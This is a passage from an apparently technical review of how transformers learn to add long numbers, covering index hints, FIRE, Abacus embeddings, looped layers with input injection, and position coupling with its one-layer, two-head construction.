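The longest sums that the FIRE models could solve grew faster than the training lengths:

| Longest training sums | Training examples | Longest sums solved | Extension ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 digits | 120 million | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 60 million | 25 digits | 1.25 |
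| 30 digits | 40 million | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 30 million | 100 digits | 2.5 |

The training sets with shorter sums contained more examples, so more data can't explain the improvement. The extension ratio of 2.5 applies to this recipe at a training length of 40 digits, but the recipe gave no extension from 10 digits.

Larger models were not reliably better. With FIRE, a model with 5 million parameters reached 80% accuracy at 100 digits, beating a model with 268 million. When the training sums went up to 30 or 40 digits, the larger size helped rotary positions and KERPLE but hurt NoPE and FIRE.

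### Combinations that helped and hurt

Zhou and colleagues also changed the parts of the recipe separately, usually with five runs for each setting.

| Part of the recipe | Schemes it helped | Schemes it hurt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Index hints | All four | None |
| Reversed format | All four | None |
| Random spaces | Rotary and KERPLE, slightly | NoPE and FIRE, markedly |
| Randomised positions | FIRE, substantially | KERPLE, markedly |

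Removing the index hints hurt performance the most. Without them, no scheme generalised beyond 40 digits. FIRE, the best scheme with hints, did badly even on 40-digit sums like those in training, as did NoPE. Rotary positions and KERPLE did moderately well on those sums. FIRE's poor result fits the calculation above, in which FIRE alone could not single out a digit in a long sum.

The hints also seem to depend on the causal mask. In preliminary experiments, models with bidirectional attention over the question consistently failed to generalise.

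Writing the most significant digit first, as in ordinary notation, lowered accuracy on long sums under every scheme. FIRE with this ordinary order did about as well as rotary positions with reversed order, but its accuracy fell beyond 60 digits. Zhou and colleagues suggest that longer chains of carries caused the decline. During training, accuracy rose gradually with ordinary order but suddenly with reversed order.

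Random spaces, which come from earlier work on addition, are filler tokens placed at random between the digits, meant to stop a model from relying on absolute positions. They may have hurt FIRE and NoPE because hints work best when each digit comes directly after its hint, and a filler token can separate the two.

Randomised positions helped FIRE but hurt KERPLE. Zhou and colleagues believe that randomising positions keeps a model from overfitting to the positions and distances in its training data. Overfitting is a greater risk for FIRE, which can learn a bias of almost any shape, than for KERPLE, which has two parameters per head. For KERPLE, the random gaps between positions may mainly have made it harder to distinguish the previous token from the one before it.

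Because of these interactions, Zhou and colleagues gave each scheme the settings that suited it best, so their main comparison is between four schemes that were each tuned separately. It shows that FIRE can do best with index hints, but not how much of its lead comes from its bias formula.

### Runs that agree on short sums and differ on long ones

Ten FIRE models that differed only in their random starting weights all had training losses close to zero after 10,000 steps and perfect accuracy at the training lengths. On longer sums, their accuracy ranged from near zero to almost perfect. Accuracy on these longer sums also rose and fell during training, although accuracy on short sums no longer changed.

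Zhou and colleagues then trained 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of starting weights and five training-data orders. Changing only the order could turn a good model into a poor one. Some starting weights did well with most orders, which Zhou and colleagues compare to a lucky lottery ticket. Stronger weight decay made success slightly more likely, but no setting made it reliable.

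The training results therefore do not indicate which model will generalise, so one has to test the models on long sums. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) makes the related point that scaling laws may predict a model's loss but do not predict its length generalisation.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shows this variation more clearly, using hundreds of runs. It trained models with rotary positions on reversed addition with hints. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that generalised well and one that did poorly.

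Exact-match scoring can create such a split, because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which changes smoothly, and the runs still fell into two groups. Making the models larger gradually raised the share of runs that succeeded and the accuracy of those runs.

Single-layer models were perfect at the training lengths but never generalised, however wide they were. When Zhao and colleagues added layers, highly successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers. This is consistent with the models using hints to match digits, which needs one layer to attach the hints to the digits and a later one to compare them.

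The split makes a best-of-ten result hard to interpret. If each run has a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 89% of the time, even though a typical run fails. The 98% result shows that a standard transformer can learn to add 100-digit numbers from sums of up to 40 digits, but it doesn't show how often training will succeed.

A scratchpad seems to make results vary less between runs, but it uses many more tokens. Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, had models rewrite the remaining digits of both operands after adding each column. They used Hard-ALiBi, in which some heads attend to only the nearest few tokens and the others have no position scheme. Models trained on up to 50 digits reached 98% accuracy at 100. Five runs still differed considerably on long sums, but less than those of Zhou and colleagues.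 Based on the format that Hou and colleagues describe, a 100-digit sum takes roughly 15,000 tokens, about 25 times as many as with hints.

### Errors and alignment

The neighbouring-digit errors on eleven-digit sums, described earlier, came from models without hints, which seem to have located the right digit only approximately. Nevermann and Gros suspect a similar weakness in delayed copying. A model can find the marker where copying starts, count the tokens already copied and then count back to the next one. They think the distance to the marker may be the hard part.

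With FIRE and index hints, more than 90% of the wrong answers on 100-digit sums had only one wrong digit, excluding two runs with accuracy near zero. The errors were spread fairly evenly over the answer. A model that had lost the alignment would get most of the later digits wrong, so these models seem to have kept the digits aligned and made occasional mistakes.

The results are consistent with independent digit errors. An accuracy of 98% on 101-digit answers corresponds to about one wrong digit in 5,000. If errors were independent, even a model with 80% accuracy would have only one wrong digit in about 89% of its wrong answers.

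Errors were split about equally between columns with and without a carry. About half of the columns in random sums produce a carry, so this is roughly the split expected if carrying made no difference. However, random sums rarely contain long chains of carries. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues provide better evidence on long chains, as their reversed models with hints also solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains.

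Models using schemes other than FIRE made systematic errors even with hints. They failed to identify where the addition starts or ends, and stopped too early. Hints show which digits belong together, but they do not mark the ends of a number. Because the hints start at a random place in the list, the model has to find the first hint of an operand to begin its answer and the last one to end it.

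## Addition from 20 to 100 digits with Abacus embeddings

Index hints let a model find a column by matching symbols, but they double the length of every sum. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) introduces Abacus embeddings, which instead encode each digit's place in the number. Models trained with them on numbers of up to 20 digits could add 100-digit numbers.

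### Numbering the digits of each number

Ordinary absolute positions count tokens from the start of the sequence to the end. Abacus embeddings start counting again at every number:

1. Find every unbroken run of digits.
2. Give the digits in each run consecutive position IDs, beginning with its first digit.
3. In training, start every run at the same random number $\beta$, drawn from 1 to $k$. At test time, start every run at 1.
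4. Look up the learned vector for each ID and add it to the digit's embedding.

McLeish and colleagues normally set $k$ to 100 and drew one $\beta$ for each batch of training sums. They wrote all numbers units first and without padding, so 653 + 49 = 702 became 356+94=207. With $\beta = 17$, the IDs are:

| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
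| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Abacus ID in training | 17 | 18 | 19 | – | 17 | 18 | – | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Abacus ID at test time | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Digits of the same significance share an ID even when the operands differ in length. Suppose the model has just written the units digit of the answer, which has ID 17. The two tens digits it must add next have ID 18, and the three digits that determine the carry (the units digits of both operands and of the answer) have ID 17. The model can attend to digits whose ID is one higher than the current digit's to get the column sum, and to digits with the same ID to get the carry. These ID differences stay the same in every later column and at every length, while the offsets in tokens still grow as the sum gets longer.

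The units column is an exception because the model predicts the units digit of the answer at the equals sign, which has no Abacus ID. The model has to find the first digit of each operand in some other way, perhaps from the position of the plus sign.

A head can match Abacus IDs in one attention step, whereas using hints takes two. A 100-digit sum also has at most 303 tokens with Abacus embeddings, compared with 608 with hints.

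The scheme needs units-first numbers because it counts from the first digit of each number. In 653 + 49, counting from the left would give the 6 and the 4 the same ID, pairing hundreds with tens. Counting from the right would align the operands, but it can't assign IDs to an answer the model is still writing, because the number of digits to come is unknown. McLeish and colleagues suggest automatically reversing numbers wherever they occur in a text. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists having to reverse the output again as one limitation of units-first training.

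Abacus embeddings apply only to digits, so the model needs another source of information about the order of the other tokens. In most experiments, this source was the causal mask alone, as in NoPE. Adding Abacus embeddings to FIRE or rotary positions also improved accuracy on long sums, but McLeish and colleagues did not test these combinations on ordinary text.

### Why k limits the length

Abacus embeddings are still absolute positions, so an ID that never occurs in training has an untrained vector. If the training operands have up to $n$ digits, their sum has up to $n+1$, and the highest ID in training is $k+n$. Adding two $N$-digit numbers can require $N+1$ IDs. The vectors therefore cover every such sum only if

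$$N \le k + n - 1.$$

With $n = 20$ and $k = 100$, the limit is 119 digits. Without the random start, the highest trained ID would be 21, and the model would have no usable vectors for longer sums.

Random-start APE failed on long sums because they contained pairs of positions it had not been trained on. Abacus embeddings largely avoid this problem, because the digits that have to match have equal or neighbouring IDs, and short sums contain all such pairs. A smaller version of the problem remains, because IDs are never more than 20 apart in the training sums but can be 100 apart in a 100-digit sum. Training does not determine the attention scores for the more distant pairs, so the model may give some of them too much weight. Its accuracy on long sums suggests that this seldom happens.

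### Training on 20-digit numbers

The main models were decoders with 16 layers, and the largest had about 122 million parameters. The training set contained 20 million sums, with each of the 400 combinations of operand lengths from 1 to 20 digits equally common. This variety of lengths may matter as much as the Abacus embeddings, because shared positions alone were not enough for Shintani's single-layout models.

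Each model trained for 24 hours on a single Nvidia RTX A4000 graphics card. The loss counted only the answer digits, because also training the models to predict the question's random digits made them less accurate in the same training time. McLeish and colleagues report the mean of three runs rather than the best run.

The evaluation used 100 sums for each pair of operand lengths up to 100, including unequal lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The main score is the average over all pairs in which at least one operand has more than 20 digits. In most of these pairs, both operands have fewer than 100 digits, so the score is not the accuracy at 100 digits. Many pairs combine a long operand with a short one, and past the end of the short one the model only has to copy the long operand's remaining digits and pass on any carry. However, unequal operands test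 whether the model can align numbers without padding.

On this measure, a standard decoder scored 92.9% with Abacus embeddings and far lower with FIRE or NoPE. FIRE had no index hints here, and Zhou and colleagues had already found that it did badly without them.

McLeish and colleagues therefore also trained models with hints and randomised FIRE on 20-digit sums. Their results were similar to those of Zhou and colleagues, whose best model generalised from 20 digits to 25. McLeish and colleagues caution that other starting weights might have done better, but the gap between 25 digits and 100 is large.

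*Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contextualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of addition data, with operands of up to 40 digits, to test a scheme called TAPE. In TAPE, the position vectors change from layer to layer according to the content of the tokens. FIRE averaged 27.0% accuracy, and TAPE improved on that by about a fifth. The comparison did not include Abacus embeddings, but it supports the finding that FIRE struggles with these sums when nothing marks the columns.

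A simpler task tested alignment without carrying. The model received two strings of bits, such as 001 and 00000, and had to write a string as long as the longer one with the 1 in its original place, here 00100. After training on strings of up to 20 bits, models with Abacus embeddings generalised further than those with FIRE or NoPE in every architecture. They did worse than on addition, mostly because they wrote one zero too many or too few. McLeish and colleagues suspect that long runs of the same token cause this error.

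Models with Abacus embeddings trained on an equal mix of addition and subtraction learned to do both with numbers much longer than those in training. McLeish and colleagues also tried multiplication and sorting, with less success on longer inputs.

### Input injection and looped layers

In a standard transformer, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Input injection adds the original embeddings $H^{(0)}$ again at every layer:

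$$H^{(\ell)} = \text{Layer}_\ell\big(H^{(\ell-1)} + H^{(0)}\big).$$

Here $H^{(0)}$ includes the Abacus vectors, so each layer gets the digits and their places directly. Otherwise, later layers would have only as much of this information as the earlier layers preserved.

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times. The effective depth is the number of layers in the block multiplied by the number of repetitions. Reusing layers saves parameters, as these models with an effective depth of 16 show:

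| Layers in the block | Repetitions | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 1 | 122 million |
| 8 | 2 | 64 million |
| 4 | 4 | 34 million |
| 2 | 8 | 19 million |
| 1 | 16 | 12 million |

McLeish and colleagues trained the looped models with a progressive loss, which combines the loss after the full number of repetitions with the loss after a smaller, randomly chosen number. This encourages the model to make progress in each repetition.

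Input injection and looping together raised accuracy outside the training lengths from 92.9% to 99.1%, cutting the error from 7.1% to 0.9%. McLeish and colleagues say input injection halved the error. The best model of effective depth 16, which applied eight layers twice, halved the error again compared with the 16-layer model with injection. Two exact halvings would leave an error of 1.8%, so at least one of the reductions must have been larger.

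### Separating position from recurrence

Abacus embeddings account for most of the gain in length from 20 digits to 100, although *Numeracy in Large Language Models* attributes it to combining them with a looped transformer. The looped models were the most accurate, but a standard decoder with Abacus embeddings still reached 92.9% accuracy. Abacus embeddings also beat FIRE and NoPE in every looped and standard design with an effective depth of 16.

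Cho and colleagues developed a nearly identical scheme at the same time. Their one-layer models, which used neither loops nor input injection, generalised from 20 digits to 135. The two studies also differ in number format, but this independent result clearly shows that looping is not necessary for such generalisation.

Recurrence helps when the position scheme is weaker. In models trained on 40-digit sums with FIRE or NoPE, a single layer applied 16 times did better on longer sums than 16 separate layers, despite having about a tenth as many parameters. Models with Abacus embeddings also benefit from recurrence. An eight-layer block applied twice did better than models with an effective depth of eight. At an effective depth of 32, looped models beat standard ones with about four times as many parameters.

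It is less clear why input injection helps. When McLeish and colleagues restricted injection to the first layer of the repeated block, accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the layers don't each need their own copy of the digit places, and that supplying the input once per repetition may be enough.

*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for input injection, which means supplying the input again in every repetition. A model that can safely loop for any length of time has to reach a fixed point, a state that another repetition leaves unchanged. Without injection, the weights alone determine the fixed points, which are almost always separate from one another, so the input can only select one of them. With injection, the fixed point itself can change with the input.

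Labovich tested this on prefix sums, a running total over a string of bits. After training on 32-bit strings, looped models without injection got none of the 512-bit strings right. The looped addition models, which had injection, did reach fixed points. In one 100-digit example, repeating a single layer gradually improved the answer, which then stayed the same through further repetitions.

Experiments on other tasks disagree about how much injection matters. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examined a looped model trained with injection and stopped injecting the input partway through its repetitions. The answer's median rank among the possible tokens went from 11 before the cut to 2,749 one repetition later, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. The trained model therefore depended on injection, but a model trained without it might have learned to preserve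 the information.

*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) compared models trained with and without injection and found no reliable benefit on its newer models. The only statistically clear effects were losses of 1.54 and 1.39 percentage points on unfamiliar test sets. Those test sets did not involve addition, so the losses don't contradict the addition results, but they are evidence against adding injection to every looped model.

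Looping can also make results less predictable. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained models on binary sums with fewer than 20 digits per operand and tested them on 20 to 60. Some looped runs stayed accurate on much longer sums, while others failed on sums only slightly longer than those in training. The standard deviation between runs was 8.7 percentage points when the models always looped 20 times and 12.2 points when they looped once per digit. For standard transformers it was below 1 point, because every run did badly.

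These figures come from a generous measure that picks the best number of repetitions after checking the answers. Randomly varying the number of repetitions during training reduced the differences between runs. Progressive loss also varies this number, which may help explain why the looped models with Abacus embeddings gave fairly consistent results.

### Beyond 100 digits

McLeish and colleagues raised $k$ to add longer numbers. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula above, gives the longest operands whose sum is certain to fit within the trained IDs.

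| Longest training operands | $k$ | Highest ID in training | Longest operands that always fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 digits | 25 | 45 | 44 digits |
| 20 digits | 50 | 70 | 69 digits |
| 20 digits | 75 | 95 | 94 digits |
| 20 digits | 101 | 121 | 120 digits |
| 30 digits | 175 | 205 | 204 digits |
| 40 digits | 175 | 215 | 214 digits |

With $k = 101$, five looped models trained on 20-digit numbers all reached at least 95% accuracy on sums of up to 120 digits, an extension ratio of 6. The highest ratio McLeish and colleagues report is 6.8, for training on 30 digits. Both ratios equal the limits in the table (120/20 and 204/30), so they depend on the choice of $k$ as well as on what the models learned.

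The limit also affects the test on operands of equal length, with more than 100 but fewer than 160 digits. With 20-digit training and the usual $k$ of 100, only sums of up to 119 digits are certain to stay within the trained vectors. A model that added perfectly whenever it had trained vectors would therefore solve sums at only about a third of the lengths in this test. Training on 40-digit numbers raises the limit to 139 digits and the share to about two thirds. McLeish and colleagues found that longer training sums improved results beyond 100 digits, and attribute part of the improvement to the additional trained vectors.

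Accuracy can fall before the IDs run out. In models trained on numbers of up to 40 digits with $k = 175$, the highest IDs worked poorly because training had seldom updated their vectors. An operand contains ID 214, the highest, only if it has 40 digits and starts at 175, which happens once in 7,000 operands. ID 100 can fall on any digit, depending on the random start, so it appears in about 12% of operands, 820 times as often as ID 214.

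McLeish and colleagues suggest training for longer as a remedy, but they kept to their limit of one day on one GPU. Raising $k$ without training for longer spreads the same amount of training over more vectors. Cho and colleagues also found that training on longer sums helped at much greater lengths. With their scheme, training on up to 80 digits was not enough for 500-digit sums, but training on up to 160 digits worked well.

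Another drawback is that the scheme needs a separate token for each digit. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) criticise digit-position methods for this in *FoNE* and represent an entire number as one token. Each digit gets two entries in the token's vector, the cosine and sine of an angle set by the number's remainder after division by a power of ten. Digits with the same place value always occupy the same entries, so no attention head has to align them.

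On decimal addition with six-digit numbers, this method reached 99% accuracy with 6,400 training examples, 64 times fewer than separate digit tokens needed. The training and test numbers had the same maximum length, so the result shows that the method learns efficiently but doesn't test whether it generalises to longer sums.

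## Addition from 30 to 200 digits with coupled positions

Cho and colleagues' position coupling differs from Abacus embeddings mainly in format. It keeps the operands in their usual order and gives IDs to the plus and equals signs as well as the digits.

### Assigning the IDs

Position coupling uses a learned table of position vectors, as in APE, and changes only which vector each token gets:

1. Split the sequence into groups of consecutive tokens. For addition, the groups are the first operand with the plus sign, the second operand, and the equals sign with the answer.
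2. Number the tokens within each group consecutively, so that digits of equal significance get the same ID.
3. In training, start the numbering at a random number. In testing, start at a fixed one.
4. Give the markers at the start and end of the sequence the ID 0.

Cho and colleagues pad the numbers with zeros and reverse only the answer, so 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653+049=2070. If the lowest ID is 5, the tokens get these IDs:

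| Token | start | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The three units digits have ID 8, the tens 7 and the hundreds 6. Both signs have ID 9, because each is next to a units digit. The extra leading digit of the answer has ID 5, which no other token shares. If the plus sign belonged to the second operand's group, it would also get ID 5, and the shared ID would link two unrelated tokens.

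The model predicts each answer digit at the preceding token, whose ID is always one higher. At the equals sign, with ID 9, it needs the 3 and the 9, which have ID 8. After writing the 2, with ID 8, it needs the 5 and the 4, which have ID 7. The digits that determine the carry have the same ID as the current token. The offsets in IDs are therefore always 1 and 0, even for the units column, which is an exception with Abacus embeddings. Counted in tokens, the offsets in this layout change with the length of the sum and from column to column.

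An $n$-digit sum uses $n+2$ IDs besides 0. The highest ID in the table therefore limits the length of the sums, and Cho and colleagues set it to 202 to allow 200-digit operands.

### Results up to 200 and 500 digits

The main models had one layer, four heads and 512-entry vectors. Training each model for 50,000 steps on a set of one million sums took at most ten hours on one graphics card.

Each operand was equally likely to have any number of digits up to the maximum. Drawing the numbers at random would have given nine operands in ten the maximum length. This choice can greatly affect accuracy. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained restricted transformers that convert into readable Python code. Rebalancing the operand lengths raised exact-match accuracy on addition from 2.7% to 58.5%, although that test did not involve longer sums.

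Cho and colleagues trained eight models for each maximum length, one for each combination of two training sets and four random seeds. In the table, a length counts as solved if the median accuracy is above 95%, which is the standard they used.

| Longest training operands | Longest operands solved | Extension ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 digits | 70 digits | 7.0 |
| 20 digits | 135 digits | 6.75 |
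| 30 digits | 200 digits | 6.67 |
| 40 digits | 200 digits, the longest tested | 5.0 |

Random-start APE also trains every position vector, but it did badly on long sums, so the gain comes from sharing IDs between matching digits.

The models never trained on long sums, but long sums influenced the results because Cho and colleagues kept the version of the model from each run with the lowest validation loss on 200-digit sums. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on long sums can rise and fall during training, so a version chosen on short sums alone might do worse.

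The 500-digit result mentioned earlier came from a separate experiment, in which a one-layer model with two heads trained for a million steps with IDs up to 1,003. That result required training on up to 160 digits rather than 80, even though going from 80 digits to 500 is a ratio of only 6.25, lower than the ratios for 10, 20 and 30 digits. The extension ratio of nearly 7 therefore did not carry over to longer sums, although the training set-up was also different.

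Other architectures have since handled much longer numbers. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) reports that models called DFSTs added 5,000-digit numbers after training on numbers of at most five digits, though success varied with the training schedule.

### How one layer with two heads can add

Cho and colleagues prove that a decoder with one layer and two heads can add correctly, using coupled positions, for operands of up to

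$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits, where $d$ is the number of entries in each token's vector. With 512 entries, this is about 2.26 × 10⁷⁴ digits. The proof constructs suitable weights.

The length can grow exponentially because the construction writes each ID in binary, as a vector of $P$ entries that are each 1 or −1. There are $2^P$ such vectors. The dot product of a vector with itself is $P$, and with any other it is at most $P-2$, so a head can always distinguish a matching ID from the rest. Each token stores two of these vectors, one for its own ID and one for the next higher ID. The token's other 17 entries hold the digit and intermediate results.

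The first head computes the column sum without the carry. It compares the current token's ID with the next higher ID stored in each earlier token, so it matches the two operand digits in the column to be added, whose IDs are one lower than the current token's. The construction gives the start marker, which counts as zero, the same score as a match. The marker and the two digits each get a third of the weight, so multiplying the average by three gives the sum of the digits. If no operand digit matches, all the weight goes to the start marker, so the sum is zero.

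The second head gathers the digits needed for the carry by matching tokens that have the same ID as the current token. These are the operand digits $a_k$ and $b_k$ in the column just completed and the answer digit $s_k$ written there. The start marker also receives weight, so the head averages over four tokens and multiplies the result by four to get $a_k + b_k + s_k$. The feedforward layer then subtracts $2s_k$, which it can do because $s_k$ is the current token.

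The result reveals the carry. Addition in column $k$ satisfies $a_k + b_k + c_k = s_k + 10c_{k+1}$, where $c_k$ is the carry into the column and $c_{k+1}$ the carry out of it. Rearranging gives

$$a_k + b_k - s_k = 10c_{k+1} - c_k.$$

Each carry is 0 or 1, so the right-hand side is 9 or 10 if there is a carry out and −1 or 0 otherwise.

The feedforward layer divides this number by ten and adds it to the first head's column sum, together with a constant of 0.21. The last digit before the decimal point is then the next answer digit. For 653+049=2070, the steps are:

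| Current token | Sum from the first head | $a_k+b_k-s_k$ | Combined value | Next digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| = | 3 + 9 = 12 | 0 | 12.21 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 9 − 2 = 10 | 10.21 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 5 + 4 − 0 = 9 | 7.11 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 6 + 0 − 7 = −1 | 0.11 | 0 |

At the equals sign, the second head attends only to the two signs and the start marker, which all count as zero, so there is no carry into the units column. The constant 0.21 keeps the combined value in the right range even if each head's output is off by up to 0.1.

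The second head also signals when to stop. While the model writes the ordinary columns, the start marker gets a quarter of the head's attention weight. At the leading digit, whose position ID no operand digit shares, the marker's weight rises to a half, and the model ends the answer.

The construction's weights depend on the length of the sum. To keep the attention errors below 0.1, the score of a match must exceed every other score by at least $\ln N + 6$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. For a 200-digit sum, this margin is about 12.4. Short sums need a smaller margin, so training on them may not produce one this large. The proof also leaves out the normalisation layers that the trained models had.

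Trained models nevertheless seem to use a similar method. Cho and colleagues inspected the attention of a two-head model trained on sums of up to five digits. Averaged over 10,000 six-digit sums, its attention closely resembled the pattern in the proof.

### One layer without positions

A one-layer decoder with no position scheme predicts the same digit after the equals sign regardless of the order of the tokens before it. Rearranging those tokens reorders the key-value pairs but leaves the query at the equals sign unchanged. The attention output is a weighted average of the values, so it stays the same. Everything after attention works on each position separately, so the predicted digit also stays the same. The argument holds for any number of heads.

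To find the highest accuracy this allows, Cho and colleagues grouped questions with the same digits and counted those with the most common answer in each group. The limit is 100% for one-digit sums, where the order of the operands does not matter, but only 32.9% for two-digit sums. Index hints do not help a single layer either, because each hint is a separate token and nothing links it to the digit beside it.

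The result leaves open whether one layer could add using relative biases or rotary positions.

### More layers and other number formats

In models trained on up to 30 digits, going from one layer to five made little difference, but a sixth slightly lowered the median accuracy on long sums. The best six-layer run was still nearly perfect at 200 digits, so the extra depth only made success less consistent. A deeper model can represent the one-layer solution, but Cho and colleagues suspect that it more easily learns a shortcut that works only at the training lengths.

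The number format mattered more for small models. One-layer models generalised almost perfectly when the numbers were padded and either the answer alone or all the numbers were reversed. Without any reversal, padding still helped, but accuracy fell slightly even at the training lengths.

The proof suggests why padding helps. The first head multiplies by three because it averages over the start marker and two digits. Without padding, the head would average over only two tokens once the shorter operand ran out, and a lone 6 would become 9. The model would have to learn a separate rule for such columns.

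Six-layer models did better than one-layer models on numbers without padding or reversal, probably because these formats require a more complicated method. With padding and reversal, the six-layer models did slightly worse than the one-layer models.

Coupled IDs also work with rotary positions. Cho and colleagues trained 12-layer models on up to 40 digits and rotated the queries and keys by angles based on the coupled IDs. Ordinary rotary positions failed as soon as sums exceeded 40 digits, while the coupled version generalised much better, up to 100 digits. During training, they also multiplied the angles by a random whole number from 1 to 5 to prepare the model for larger rotations, so coupling may not account for the whole gain.

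### Comparison with index hints and Abacus embeddings

Cho and colleagues compared position coupling with their own version of index hints, because the original code was not available. After training on sums of up to 30 digits, models with hints solved sums of at most 50 digits and failed completely at 70 digits and above. One-layer models with hints hardly learned the training sums. This is consistent with the fact that matching hints requires two attention steps.

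These models used either random-start APE or no position scheme, so they were not the strongest models with hints. The FIRE models of Zhou and colleagues did no better when trained on up to 30 digits, reaching 45, but they reached 100 when trained on up to 40.

Coupling also avoids the extra tokens that hints add. Not counting the markers at either end, a 200-digit sum has 603 tokens with coupled positions but 1,208 in the hint format of Zhou and colleagues. An outside program supplies the position IDs, so the model doesn't need to generate hints.

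Abacus embeddings are closer to position coupling, and the choice between them depends mainly on the format. Abacus requires numbers written with the units digit first, but they don't need padding. Coupling leaves the operands in ordinary notation, but the program that assigns the IDs needs the position where the question ends and the length of the padded operands.

### Alignment supplied by the designer

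In *Position as Probability*, Lee (2025) objects that index hints, Abacus embeddings and position coupling all specify which tokens the network should align. Lee calls this hand-crafted supervision and argues that such methods fail when the pattern changes.

For addition, the objection is largely correct, because alignment is the main difficulty in longer sums and the coupled IDs supply it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a known relationship between token positions and a suitable input format. Their results are therefore good evidence that a transformer can extend column addition to long numbers once the columns are marked, but not that it can work out the columns itself.

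The IDs depend only on the lengths of the numbers, so 653 + 049 and 111 + 222 get the same IDs, which therefore do not reveal the answer. The model still has to learn which IDs to attend to, how to add two digits and how to work out the carry. Shintani found that shared IDs failed in small models trained on a single length.

### Structural symmetry in addition

Teaching the alignment through training examples instead of position vectors could weaken the objection. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*. The symmetry in the title is that every column follows the same rule, so moving a sum one column to the left also moves its answer one column to the left.

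Like Jelassi and colleagues, they used encoders that produce all the answer digits at once, and they padded the numbers to a fixed width, but on the left instead of the right. With a width of four, 123 + 4095 becomes _123+4095, and the model outputs 4218 at the positions of the second operand. The matching digit of the first operand is then always five tokens earlier, even if the operands differ in length or the answer has an extra digit. A model with relative positions can use this same distance for every column.

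After training on numbers of up to five digits, the relative models could add numbers approaching 50 digits. Accuracy varied considerably between checkpoints, and Sabbaghi and colleagues used a small set of longer sums to choose the best one. Accuracy declined gradually with length and dropped sharply at 50 digits, where the operands filled the layout and left no padding between them. The extension ratio is close to 10, but as in Jelassi and colleagues' experiment, the number of tokens did not grow.

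The model with absolute positions failed on sums of six or more digits. Sabbaghi and colleagues then added shifted copies of the training sums by writing the same number of zeros after both operands, so 12 + 39 also appeared as 1200 + 3900. The model got more than 99.9% of the shifted sums right but still failed on longer sums without the added zeros. On ten-digit sums, most of its mistakes were in the units digit, although it could add single digits well.

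The model had learned a false pattern from the shifted examples, in which the units column contained zeros whenever the high columns contained nonzero digits. Each column had appeared with a variety of digits, but distant columns had never done so in the same example. The paper also proves, for a simplified one-layer model on a related task, that gradient descent with relative positions generalises to unseen positions, while absolute positions fail even with such shifted data.

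The relative scheme does not require the numbers to be at fixed places in the sequence. In another test, Sabbaghi and colleagues put up to 20 random tokens before, between and after the operands. They chose the position vector for each pair of digits by significance, so two units digits always got the same vector, however far apart they were. Accuracy was about as good as without the extra tokens. This shows that a program can mark the columns inside a longer text, but the designer still has to reserve particular attention heads for addition.

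Carries remained a problem even with the columns marked. The hard cases were cascades, in which a carry passes through several columns that each sum to 9. Accuracy fell markedly as cascades got longer, but not when many neighbouring columns each produced a carry on their own. Only about one in 5,000 random 50-digit sums contains a cascade longer than any possible with five digits, so average accuracy hardly reflects this weakness. Accuracy on long cascades improved when half the training sums were random and half were chosen to include more such cascades.

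An encoder that writes all the digits at once has to follow the whole chain of carries, but a decoder can work out each carry from the column it has just completed if it writes the units first. With position coupling, a long chain of carries therefore requires no extra step.

### Predicted and learned positions

In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) let the model supply some of the position IDs. They also give a theoretical reason why coupling helps. They prove that length generalisation is possible in an idealised attention model if each new token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens and those tokens lie within a fixed distance of one another.

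Addition meets the condition on the number of tokens, because two digits are enough for the column sum and three for the carry. It fails the condition on distance, because matching digits move further apart as the numbers get longer. Coupling restores that condition by giving matching digits equal or neighbouring position IDs. The proof assumes that all the other tokens are random and share no IDs, so it does not apply exactly to addition.

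In experiments, the number of relevant tokens affected how well models generalised. Golowich and colleagues trained models to find the parity of a bit string using intermediate steps. The models generalised best when each step added one bit and did worse when it added up to four, even though the larger steps made the output shorter.

In ordinary coupling, a program must supply the ID of every answer token in advance. This is easy for addition because the IDs count down from the equals sign. But when the task is to follow a chain of variable assignments, the next ID depends on which variable comes next, so the program can't supply it without solving part of the task for the model. *Predictive Position Coupling* gives the model a second output that predicts the ID of the next token. The predicted token and ID then become the next input.

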